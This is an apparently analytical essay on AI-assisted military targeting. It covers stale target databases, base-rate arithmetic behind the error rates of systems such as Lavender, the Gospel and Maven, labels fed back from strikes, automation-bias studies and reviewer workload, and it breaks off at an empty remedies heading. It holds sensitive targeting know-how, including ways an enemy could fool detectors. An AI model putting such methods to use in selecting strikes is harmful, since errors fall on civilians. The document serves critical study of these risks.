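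All this testimony comes from the government that dropped the bombs. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that China at first rejected the explanation and said American weapons technology ruled out an accident. But the officials' account is unflattering to their own agencies, and it fits how such databases worked, though that doesn't prove every detail.

The US government promised to speed up critical updates, ask other governments where their buildings were, and require officials to report whenever a foreign embassy moved. It is less clear that the checks became independent. According to the Los Angeles Times, the April 2026 doctrine describes MIDB as the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists. If MIDB wrongly lists a market as a fuel depot, a search of its no-strike entries will probably find nothing at that address, which will seem to confirm the wrong listing.

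### Expiry dates, alerts and traceable copies

An expiry date shows users when a record is old, for instance by turning it amber five years after its last revalidation, but rechecking records takes analysts' time. Suppose an agency holds 100,000 records, each recheck takes two hours, and an analyst works 1,600 hours a year. A five-year limit would need 25 full-time analysts. A two-year limit would need about 63, and if 1 per cent of records went out of date each year, it would cut the share of wrong records from about 2.5 to 1 per cent. Setting short limits for rented offices and long ones for runways would need fewer analysts than a short limit for every record. The limits should also reflect the harm a mistake would do, so that buildings in residential streets are rechecked sooner.

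Expiry dates work only if people or software act on them. Aydogan, citing CNN's sources, reports that the Pentagon's targeting platform flagged old records before the first strikes on Iran, but that commanders who wanted to move quickly set the alerts aside. Software could instead block an expired record from a strike list until a named officer accepts the risk in writing. But analysts with thousands of expired records to review may press "revalidated" after a glance, which would give old information a new date.

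Change alerts direct analysts to the records most likely to be wrong. Suppose software compares new imagery and public data with the same 100,000 records, of which about 1,000 change in a year. If it catches 80 per cent of the changes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the unchanged records, analysts get 5,750 alerts a year, of which only 14 per cent are real. Checking them all, at half an hour each, would still take less than two analysts' time. I would therefore fund alerts before imposing a short expiry date on every record, and keep some routine checks for the 200 changes the software misses.

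Analysts using imagery alone would probably not have identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, since nothing visible from above set it apart, but its address was in the phone book. Software could compare target records with public sources such as Google Maps and flag conflicts for a person to review. The Los Angeles Times reports that the Pentagon introduced an AI effort along these lines in June 2026. A conflict should prompt a check rather than change the record automatically, because public sources can also be wrong. Some Yugoslav government maps from after 1996 still did not show the embassy's new site, and an enemy could plant a false entry to protect a real depot.

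If copies are traceable, the original database can send out a correction after an error. It keeps a list of which systems took which version, sends each of them the change, and marks those that haven't confirmed it. Older applications would need rebuilding to confirm corrections, and the list would be sensitive because it would reveal which headquarters were interested in which places. If a bad source appears in 300 records, an analyst still has to decide for each one whether the other sources support it. At ten minutes a record, that takes 50 hours. Deleting the source automatically would be quicker, but could leave a correct record with no visible support.

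The DIA would prefer fewer copies of MARS. Its chief information officer, Doug Cossa, told an industry event in 2024 that the long-term aim was to keep the database in one place and control what each user and device could see, Defense One reports. Users would then get both corrections and new mistakes as soon as an analyst made them, and they would have no older copy to check against.

No agency can keep every record in the world current, as Tenet told Congress, so much of the checking has to wait until a commander chooses targets. Officials proposed this at the 1999 briefing, and one said they could revalidate the areas around chosen targets without redoing the whole database. At two hours per target, 50 analysts could check 1,000 targets in a week if recent pictures and reports were already in the files. For North Korea, the agencies first had to collect new imagery and other intelligence,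 so a commander who wants a current list on the first day of a war has to order the work long before.

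## How automated target lists are made and how often they are wrong

Analysts once found nearly every candidate target themselves. Software now proposes many of them by spotting objects in images, combining intelligence about buildings, or scoring people on how closely they resemble known fighters. Armed forces call all three kinds of result "targets", although an error means something different for each.

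| List | Inputs | Output | Threshold | A false entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in imagery | Drone video and satellite pictures | A box with a label and a score | The score above which the software draws a box | A bus labelled as a launcher |
| Buildings | Database records, imagery, intercepts, links between people and places | A proposed site and its supposed use | Seldom public, perhaps a minimum number of supporting reports | A building with another use, or one that a suspect has left |
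| People | Phone, location and social data on a whole population | A score for each person | The score above which a person becomes a suspect | A civilian whose data resembles a fighter's |

Maven covers the first two. It detects objects and cross-references military databases with open sources, which might include social media posts containing hints of enemy movements, according to Defense One.

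An analyst can often catch a false detection of an object by checking the image again. This may not work for a building, because the image can be clear while the building's recorded function is years out of date, as with the school in Minab. For a person, there may be no image to check, and the score measures only how closely they resemble members of an armed group. Showing that they belong to one requires separate evidence.

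### How a 1 per cent error rate fills half a list

Suppose that 10,000 of 1,000,000 people in an area are fighters. A system finds 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. Its list then holds 9,000 fighters and 9,900 non-fighters. Precision, the share of flagged people who really are fighters, is 9,000 out of 18,900, or about 48 per cent. In general,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi+q\,(1-\pi)}$$

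where π is the share of fighters in the population, *s* the share of fighters the system finds, and *q* the share of others it wrongly flags. An officer who hears that the system clears 99 per cent of civilians may assume that about 1 per cent of the list is wrong. In fact more than half is, because the area has 99 non-fighters for every fighter.

Raising the threshold shortens the list and usually improves it. The second row of this table shows the case above, and the other rates are invented.

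| Threshold | Fighters found | Others flagged | Fighters listed | Others listed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 97% | 5% | 9,700 | 49,500 | 16% |
| Low | 90% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 7,000 | 990 | 88% |
| Very high | 40% | 0.01% | 4,000 | 99 | 98% |

Moving from "low" to "high" takes 8,910 non-fighters off the list, but also 2,000 fighters. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), a mathematical paper on systems that flag people by matching attributes, finds the same pattern. As the system requires more matches, false flags fall very quickly. The share of real targets it finds holds steady at first and then drops, so precision may improve more slowly than a simple calculation suggests. Near-perfect precision is mostly of theoretical interest because a system that strict flags almost nobody.

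Lowering the threshold from "high" to "low" adds 10,910 names, of whom only 2,000, or 18 per cent, are fighters. When a commander asks for a longer list, most of the added names are therefore civilians, even though the list as a whole is still 48 per cent correct.

Precision also depends on how common fighters are where an army uses the system. If the same million people included only 1,000 fighters, the "low" setting would list 900 fighters and 9,990 others, a precision of 8 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to satellite images. Suppose software divides an image into a million patches, ten of which contain launchers. If it finds nine and wrongly marks 0.01 per cent of the other patches, the analyst gets nine real launchers and 100 false ones. One person can go through those 109 patches in a morning, but seriously checking 18,900 people would take a large staff months.

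### How Lavender scores people

The best-documented list of people is Israel's. Human Rights Watch (2024), a campaigning and research organisation, describes Lavender as a tool that uses machine learning to score residents of Gaza on their suspected membership of an armed group. Officers reportedly set the score above which a person can become a target. Lavender probably uses positive-unlabelled learning, in which developers give the program data on people the army already suspects and it looks for people with similar characteristics in the general population.

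The difficulty is that nobody has a list of confirmed civilians to compare them with. Everyone outside the known group is simply unlabelled, and some of them are fighters whom the army hasn't found. What the program can estimate directly is the chance that somebody with certain characteristics, *x*, is already in the known group. If that group contains only fighters, and is a fair sample of all fighters, then

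$$P(\text{fighter}\mid x)=\frac{P(\text{known}\mid x)}{c}$$

where *c* is the share of all fighters whom the army already knows. Suppose the program gives a man a 10 per cent chance of being in the known group. If the army knows a fifth of all fighters, the chance that he is one is 50 per cent. If it knows only an eighth, the chance is 80 per cent. Since nobody can count unknown fighters, *c* is partly a guess. Public accounts don't specify whether Lavender makes this conversion at all, so a score of 80 on its scale may not mean an 80 per cent chance of anything.

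It is also unclear which characteristics Lavender uses. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who led Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a very similar "target machine". Human Rights Watch reports that this machine could raise suspicion about a person because of their social connections, membership of a chat group with a suspect, or repeated changes of phone or address.

### What officers said about Lavender, and what the army denied

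*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with such tools. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks. The army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence, although it knew of errors in about 10 per cent of cases. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man.

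At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks take about 206 hours of work. At an hour each, they would take 37,000 hours, or 37 ten-hour days for 100 analysts. The 20-second check can catch only women who were wrongly listed. If half of the 9,900 non-fighters in the earlier example were women, removing them would raise precision from 48 to 65 per cent, but every wrongly listed man would remain.

The 10 per cent presumably refers to people on the list, which would mean some 3,700 wrong names out of 37,000. It can't be the share of all civilians whom Lavender wrongly flagged, because 10 per cent of Gaza's roughly 2.2 million people is already 220,000. As an estimate of precision, it has several weaknesses:

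- It came from an internal test done by hand. If that test covered 300 names, chance alone would leave a margin of more than three percentage points either way.
- The result depends on who counts as a fighter. The training data included some civil defence workers, according to Fortune (2024), which could not verify the officers' claims. Reviewers using an equally broad definition might have counted such people as correct.
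- The threshold moved. Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview with a legal researcher and a computer scientist, say that the army lowered it when aircraft were still available after the day's targets had been hit. A test at a higher threshold would then understate the errors among the names added later.

Woodcock and Rehak rely heavily on Abraham's reporting, along with work by the Associated Press, so their agreement with him is not an independent measurement. They consider the system he describes technically plausible.

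A strike may go wrong even when the name on the list is correct. The officers described another tool, "Where's Daddy?", that alerted operators when a marked person entered a place such as his family's home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool with this function, and warned that phone data can't reliably place a particular person in a particular building, because people in a war swap handsets and numbers. Suppose the name is right 90 per cent of the time, the man has his phone with him 80 per cent of the time, and the software picks the right building 90 per cent of the time. If those errors are independent, all three are right in only about 65 per cent of cases. Facial recognition can also fail. Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* recalls a March 2024 *New York Times* report that such software had misidentified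 civilians in Gaza as militants and led to wrongful detentions.

The Israeli military (IDF) disputes much of this. The IDF (2024) objected that the reports relied on unidentified sources. According to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), it said in the same statement that its data tools "do not generate orders for strikes", that analysts must investigate each suggestion independently, and that an authorised officer must approve it. Diario TI's *Qué se sabe de la tecnología que Israel usa para elegir objetivos* reports that the IDF also calls Lavender a database and denies using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether somebody is one.

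That last denial appears to conflict with a public presentation given in February 2023, before the war. In it, the officer who headed AI and data science at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that was first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes that this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The presentation doesn't show how officers used the tool after October 2023, and Human Rights Watch could not document when and where they used it.

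Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on an international law site, calls the two accounts "at least partially consonant". In both, software suggests targets and a person approves them, so the dispute is mainly about what that person did before approving. The article argues that the lists could work as a specialised search engine if enough analysts then studied each entry. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence institute, calls for other evidence, such as phone signals or human sources, unless the model is nearly certain, and preferably even then. To avoid double counting, those signals would have to be ones the score didn't already use.

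Critics of the reporting also have a fair point that it is hard to verify. Diario TI reports that Shlomi Ben-Meir of CAMERA, a pro-Israel media monitoring group, said nobody can match the anonymous claims in *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary Abraham co-directed, to particular orders or strikes. The army could answer the main question by letting an outside body see its logs, which should show how long each review lasted and what evidence the reviewer opened.

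### The Gospel and the supply of buildings

Less is public about the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew). *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on military decision-support systems, describes it as a system for locating and evaluating buildings, bridges, tunnels, power installations and other infrastructure. The November 2023 investigation by +972 and Local Call drew on seven anonymous current and former intelligence officials, according to the news site Common Dreams. Human Rights Watch thinks the Gospel probably uses the same learning method as Lavender.

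The usual measure of its output comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, who said that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 in one day in May 2021. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* points out that these figures measure how fast targets are produced. Nobody has shown an equal rise in strikes.

The Gospel's rate of 100 targets a day also doesn't fully explain the pace of the later war. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a strongly critical analysis in +972, recounts that the chief of staff told the cabinet after about 48 hours that the air force had hit 1,500 targets. When the prime minister asked why not 5,000, he answered that the army didn't have that many approved. By day 35 the army said it had attacked 15,000, or about 430 a day. At 100 a day, the Gospel would have supplied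 3,500. The rest must have come from existing lists, other tools and analysts, or a much faster Gospel, but the published figures don't show how many came from each.

There is more reason to be cautious about a still larger figure that Woodcock and Rehak cite, 850,000 targets. According to the arms company Elbit Systems, the army's digital command system detected that many between October 2023 and the end of 2025. Woodcock and Rehak suggest that this could represent half of Gaza's population and infrastructure or more, but the count also covered Lebanon and other fronts, and it did not come from Lavender or the Gospel. Elbit later said that the figure reflected processed data, not actual targets or strikes.

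These accounts give no error rate for the Gospel, and one would be hard to interpret. According to media reports gathered by Human Rights Watch, its target categories include tunnels and other military sites, suspected militants' family homes, and "power targets", which are civilian structures that the army attacks to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. If the software correctly recognised a tower block as a power target, its developers would count that as a success, even if bombing the tower were unlawful.

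### How accurate Maven's detectors are

The published accuracy figures for Maven are old. In its first field trial, in December 2017, software searched video from a small ScanEagle drone for people, cars and types of building. It identified them correctly about 60 per cent of the time after a few days and about 80 per cent after just over a week and several updates, according to a report carried by UAS Vision. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* also gives the 80 per cent figure, but it cites the same original article, so it is not a separate measurement. In test results published in 2024, the detectors scored about 60 per cent and human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps scored 84 per cent.

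These numbers don't show that Maven got worse after 2017, since the later test may have used harder images or vehicle types that look more alike. They also don't separate missed objects from false detections. The gap between Maven and the human analysts, who got about one object in six wrong, is more useful, provided both saw the same images.

There seems to be no newer public figure for Maven. CSIS writes that MSS has improved dramatically since 2024 and can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, but it gives no accuracy rate. The closest recent figure, the 70 per cent that Ukraine's ministry gave for Delta in October 2025, has the same ambiguity. A helpful test report would give the share of real objects missed and the number of false boxes per hour of video, separately for each type of object, terrain and season.

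### Why accuracy falls when conditions change

A detector learns which patterns of pixels went with which label in its training pictures. If most of the launchers in those pictures stood on pale sand, it may have learned to recognize them partly by their dark outlines and sharp shadows. Snow, mud or low cloud changes both. The software still produces a score, and the threshold still determines who sees it, but a given score no longer corresponds to the same probability that the object is a launcher.

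Suppose a detector searches 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. In the desert it finds 90 of the launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 900 vehicles, so 90 of its 108 detections are right, or 83 per cent. In snow it finds 60 launchers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other vehicles, so 60 of its 150 detections are right, or 40 per cent. The screen may not warn the user of this drop. *Stop Saying "AI"* calls this weakness brittleness and lists it, along with biased data and false positives, among the main risks of systems that nominate targets.

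The enemy also adapts. Crews can put a launcher under a tarpaulin or build a wooden decoy, and once they learn which features the software looks for, they can hide those first.

War changes the data on people. Moving house several times and borrowing a relative's phone might be unusual in peacetime, but after an evacuation order, hundreds of thousands of civilians may do both. In the earlier example of a million people, if displacement raises the share of non-fighters whom the system flags from 1 to 3 per cent, the list gains 19,800 civilians and its precision drops from 48 to 23 per cent. If fighters also stop carrying phones and the system finds only half of them, precision drops to 14 per cent. Developers can retrain the model or raise the threshold, but they need fresh, checked examples to know how large a change to make.

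### How strikes can create false labels

Those fresh examples may come from earlier strikes, in which case errors can start to reinforce themselves. *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a summary of Ben Daniel's article by the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber, reports that when the army killed someone the algorithm had flagged, it always recorded that person as a terrorist, and so lost the chance to check the system's mistakes.

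Suppose an army starts with 1,000 confirmed fighters as training examples, then kills all 18,900 people on the list from the first calculation and records every one as a fighter. Its measured precision is now 100 per cent, but its true precision is still 48 per cent. If developers add the dead to the training data, it will contain 19,900 "fighters", about half of them wrongly labelled. The next model will then flag more people who resemble those wrongly labelled, such as people with displaced families, borrowed phones or neighbours under suspicion. The same error can happen with buildings if a damage report copies "weapons store" from the target file and somebody later reads it as confirmation.

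Missed fighters are also missing from such data, because nobody investigates people whom the system didn't flag. It isn't publicly known whether the developers of Lavender, the Gospel or Maven train them on strike records. They could avoid the problem by storing "struck" and "confirmed" as separate fields, accepting a confirmation only from evidence not used in the original score, and checking a random sample of people below the threshold. Outside investigations could supply some corrections, but TRT Haber reports that the army had examined only about 150 cases by August 2026, compared with tens of thousands of attacks.

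### Would people make better lists?

Defenders of these tools answer that the alternative is to rely on people who are tired, frightened and biased. Ynetnews reports that one officer who used Lavender considered it more reliable than a soldier on the ground and said it "operates objectively". The army told the *Washington Post*, in an article carried by the NZ Herald, that its tools had if anything "minimised collateral damage" and made the human-led process more accurate.

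According to Lebanon24's summary, *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza* (2026), an opinion article in Israel National News, notes that American forces had almost two decades in Afghanistan to study their targets, while Israel faced a hostage crisis, threats on several fronts and foreign pressure to finish quickly. Checking everything by hand might therefore have pushed the army towards cruder methods. This time pressure is a reason to sort intelligence by machine, but a much weaker reason to spend only 20 seconds checking each result, since the army also chose how many people to attack.

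David Omand, a former head of Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, the cause was human rules and not malfunctioning machines. The reported rules support him to some extent. Two of Abraham's sources said that commanders at first allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. In 100 such strikes, a 10 per cent error rate would mean ten wrongly chosen people, while the rule would allow at least 1,500 other deaths. That figure is a limit, not a count of actual deaths, and an error-free list would not have lowered it. According to Diario TI, the *New York Times* later interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and also reported a limit of 20 for planned strikes from 7 October 2023, cut to 10 on 5 November.

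*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) tests whether a machine decides better than a person, using cash bail decisions in American courts. It compares judges deciding alone, judges who saw a risk score, and the score by itself. The score alone produced substantially more false positives, meaning unnecessary cash bail, and the difference was particularly large for non-white defendants. It generally did no better at avoiding false negatives. Judges have more time than military analysts and hear both sides, so the result may not apply to war, but it is evidence against assuming that a score must be fairer than a person.

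An army could copy the design with old cases. It would give the same mix of files to analysts working alone, to analysts who see the software's score, and to the software alone. Both groups of analysts would have the same number of hours. A separate panel would use evidence such as captured membership records to decide who had been a fighter. The panel would not know the scores or which method had picked each person. Each method would need to produce about 700 names for the army to reliably tell a 10 per cent error rate from a 15 per cent one.

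Such a trial would measure errors per name, but Ben Daniel also objects that better accuracy per strike can make commanders willing to carry out far more strikes. If analysts produce 50 targets a year and get 20 per cent wrong, they make ten mistakes. A machine that produces 100 targets a day and gets 5 per cent wrong makes 1,825 mistakes a year.

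## Why reviewers accept what the system shows them

A wrong entry on a target list does no harm until somebody approves it. The long lists, tight deadlines and earlier approvals that reviewers face in a shared system can lead even those who distrust software to approve entries carelessly. Many critics expect reviewers to approve too readily because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without seeking or weighing contrary evidence. Recent experiments with soldiers and cadets have found less of this bias than the critics feared, and sometimes the opposite, but the experiments mostly leave out the pressures of a shared system.

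### Four reasons for a quick approval

Suppose the software labels a lorry as a missile launcher and an officer confirms the label within a minute. There are at least four possible reasons.

| Reason | What happened | What might have changed the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Justified reliance | In similar cases the software is right 95 per cent of the time and the officer 84 per cent. | A sign that this case is unusual |
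| Automation bias | The video shows no launch rails, but the officer trusts the label and doesn't look. | Looking at the video first |
| Lack of time | The officer wants to check the video but has 40 other targets waiting. | A shorter queue |
| Deference to rank | The officer doubts the label, but a general has already called the lorry a launcher. | A safe way to object |

The approval log looks the same in all four cases, so a short review doesn't prove automation bias. To tell the causes apart, an army would have to change one condition at a time, for example by giving some officers ten minutes instead of one. If those officers missed as many errors as the rest, lack of time would not be the main cause.

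The rate at which reviewers agree with the software doesn't show how well they judge its recommendations. Suppose ten of 100 recommendations are wrong. One reviewer rejects exactly those ten, while another rejects ten at random, which on average catches one error and discards nine sound recommendations. Both agree with the software 90 per cent of the time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, therefore defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

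Automation bias can also cause errors when the software gives no advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because no alert appeared. A reviewer makes an error of omission by concluding that there is no school because the system showed no warning about one. Kahn and colleagues also point out that an army's procedures might instruct staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. In that case, the people who wrote the procedures are at fault.

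### A test with 9,000 civilians

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a security task, with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own forces or to an enemy. After five practice pictures with feedback, they judged ten more. For these they had 7 or 10 seconds each, and parts of the aircraft were hidden.

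In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The instructions described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate varied with their familiarity with the technology. Using a statistical model, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that it rose from 19 per cent for the least familiar to a peak of 29 per cent, then fell to 22 per cent for the most familiar. They interpret this as beginner's overconfidence, in which people who know a little about AI trust it more than those who know nothing or a lot. The rate also varied with skill at the task. Participants who got all five practice pictures wrong changed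 their answer after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got all five right.

Participants who changed their answers may have been right to do so, since the advice was often correct. Even following wrong advice may have been reasonable, because participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers on the five practice pictures, and guessing would give 2.5. Someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart has good reason to listen to an adviser with "extensive testing and training". The experiment shows who relies on AI advice, but it can't show how often a trained analyst with access to the original video would accept a false target.

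### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

When the AI was wrong, the cadets changed to the wrong answer in an estimated 8.3 per cent of rounds and the civilians in 18.2 per cent. The real difference may be larger, because the cadets probably had more chances to be misled. Wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right, and the cadets had got 77 per cent of their practice pictures right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians.

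The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as well tested, whether it was a person or a machine. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. The cadets' result is encouraging, because a targeting officer should pay attention to how well a tool has performed in tests.

The study also reports that both groups often showed algorithm aversion, rejecting machine advice despite good reason to follow it. It reports this in 229 of the cadets' 516 counted rounds (44.4 per cent) and in 45.1 per cent of the civilians'. Those figures are probably too high. The paper describes counting only rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but 516 is almost exactly the number of all easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 per cent ≈ 519). If the count included every such round, many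 of the 229 "rejections" came from cadets who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

If half the advice was correct and the cadets' first answers were right as often as in practice, the cadet's first answer would already have been right in about 200 of the 229 cases. In the remaining 30 or so, the cadet would have kept a wrong answer despite correct advice. Cadets would have accepted the correction in roughly 30 other cases. Rejecting good advice half the time when their first answer was wrong is still a serious weakness, but it affects far fewer rounds than the headline figure suggests.

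It is also unclear why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI than the civilians, and West Point teaches them to work with it, but measured AI knowledge did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. Selection, military training or greater care with the task could explain the gap, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the cause. The two surveys took place three years apart, and fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets completed the test. The test also did not measure how cadets would answer after ten hours of reviewing targets.

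### Israeli personnel and Australian simulations

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a more realistic study from Israel published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested military personnel on a close replica of an AI system used in targeting. Its two experiments had 2,015 participants, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The difference was larger when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, although Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

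These results count against the idea that soldiers automatically obey a machine, but they don't show that the soldiers approved the right strikes. Suppose only 40 of 100 proposed strikes deserve approval. Reviewers who approve 70 on an intelligence officer's advice but 60 on the software's would show algorithm aversion, yet they would still wrongly approve at least 20 of the software's proposals. More detailed recommendations from the software might close the gap in approval rates without improving decisions, since detail can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing.

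The findings and the reported 20-second reviews of Lavender's suggestions could both be true, though they also seem hard to reconcile. Study participants know that researchers are watching, and they have no commander waiting for a longer list of targets. An officer who dislikes the software may still approve its suggestions quickly because the unit expects it.

In a 2024 experiment reported in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), Australian researchers put people in simulated battles and asked them to decide quickly whether to shoot, with or without software that labelled objects on the screen. In simple scenes, where participants trusted their own eyes, the labels made no significant difference to their choices. The Australian Army Research Centre concludes that people may give such data no weight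 at all, contrary to what most researchers assume. But an officer at a distant headquarters who sees only a red diamond, and can't open the video behind it, has no direct view to rely on.

Wrong advice was also much more common in the American experiments than it would be in a useful targeting system. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 research review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 500 correct labels in a row may give the next one less attention than a cadet gives each of ten pieces of advice of unknown quality.

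### The Patriot incidents of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which defend against missiles and aircraft, shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one battery hit a British Tornado and killed both crew members. On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot (FlightGlobal, 2004).

In the Tornado case, the Patriot system misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, according to another FlightGlobal article (2004) on the British Ministry of Defence's findings. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably lost power, although it seemed to the crew to be working. The ministry also listed the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training as key factors. The battery's operators had about 60 seconds to decide, according to The Times'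 *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004).

The operators relied on the wrong label, but the army had prepared them to trust the system. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had been trained to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, in which hesitation could be fatal. It also worked in Iraq, where Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable one. The Tornado's loss is therefore much better evidence that training and procedures can make a crew dependent on a label than it is of bias in individual operators.

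The odds were very different when the same software classified aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every ballistic missile engaged. Even if the software caused batteries to fire on only one sortie in 20,500, they would engage two friendly aircraft as well as the nine missiles. Two of the 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, would then be mistakes, the same rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

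In a third incident, the pilot of an American F-16 mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy air-defence system and fired on it. Better identification signals might have helped in all three cases. The board criticised the existing identification system for performing very poorly, as it had in many exercises.

The board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it. More control helps only if operators understand the system. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E, found in its fiscal year 2010 report that the Patriot had become too complex for its operators' capabilities and training.

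### When each command centre assumes another has checked

The Defense Science Board also found that people tended to assume that air-defence systems routinely shared and matched their data, even though the communication links were inadequate and a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". A shared targeting database solves much of that problem. But because every command centre sees the same record and the approvals already attached to it, each may wrongly believe that another has checked the original evidence.

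Suppose three reviewers each catch 80 per cent of wrong targets and work independently. An error gets past all of them only if each one misses it:

$$0.2\times0.2\times0.2=0.008$$

They miss 0.8 per cent. If the second and third merely trust the first, the group misses 20 per cent, the same as one person working alone. In between, suppose each later reviewer makes a real check with probability *p* and otherwise accepts the earlier approval. The share missed is then

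$$0.2\,(1-0.8p)^2$$

With real checks half the time, it is 7.2 per cent.

Careful reviewers can also miss the same errors if they all read the same file. Suppose that 15 per cent of wrong targets have files with no sign of the error, perhaps because the building changed its use after the last update. A reviewer who finds about 94 per cent of the visible errors still catches 80 per cent of all errors. Three such reviewers together find nearly every visible error but none of the hidden ones, so they miss about 15 per cent of the total. The database checks before the Belgrade embassy bombing failed in this way.

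The table applies these rates to a list of 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong.

| Arrangement | Share of errors missed | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 10 |
| Three who work independently | 0.8% | 0.4 on average |
| Three, with the later two checking half the time | 7.2% | 3.6 on average |
| Three careful reviewers with the same incomplete file | 15% | 7.5 on average |
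| Three, with the later two trusting the first | 20% | 10 |

Adding reviewers can make things worse if each relies on the others to catch errors. If three reviewers each catch only 40 per cent of errors for this reason, together they miss 21.6 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for one reviewer who felt fully responsible.

It is unclear how often reviewers accept errors in MSS or other shared systems, because the experiments tested people deciding alone, not several headquarters approving one record in turn. An army could measure this with test files that contain known errors. If two reviewers work independently and each misses 20 per cent of the errors, they should both miss about 4 per cent of them. If they both miss the same 15 per cent, they are either copying each other or relying on the same flawed evidence.

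A system can make reviewers less likely to copy each other by hiding earlier votes until a reviewer has recorded a judgement, and by showing which sources each person opened. When four agencies vet a target, for example, a commander should be able to see whether the four analysts examined different evidence or all read the same summary.

### Fourteen minutes per target

Even independent reviewers need time. Suppose 20 of them work 12 hours each and have to check 1,000 targets:

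$$\frac{20\times12\times60}{1{,}000}=14.4\text{ minutes per target}$$

That assumes no breaks, no meetings and only one reviewer for each target. If three people review each target, each has 4.8 minutes. American officials hope advanced AI could make 5,000 targets a day possible, and at that rate a single reviewer would have less than three minutes per target.

Some targets take much less time to review than others. If 900 are simple and take five minutes each, the same staff have 99 minutes for each of the remaining 100. But someone has to identify the difficult ones first, and an outdated record may look simple because nothing in its file contradicts it. If the software sorts such a record into the five-minute group, the reviewer may never open the source that would show that it is outdated.

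If a commander wants an hour's work on every target, these 20 people can check 240 targets a day. Checking 1,000 would take them just over four days, and doing it in one day would take 84 reviewers. The original 20 would be 760 hours short of finishing in a day, and telling them to be more sceptical would not give them more time.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

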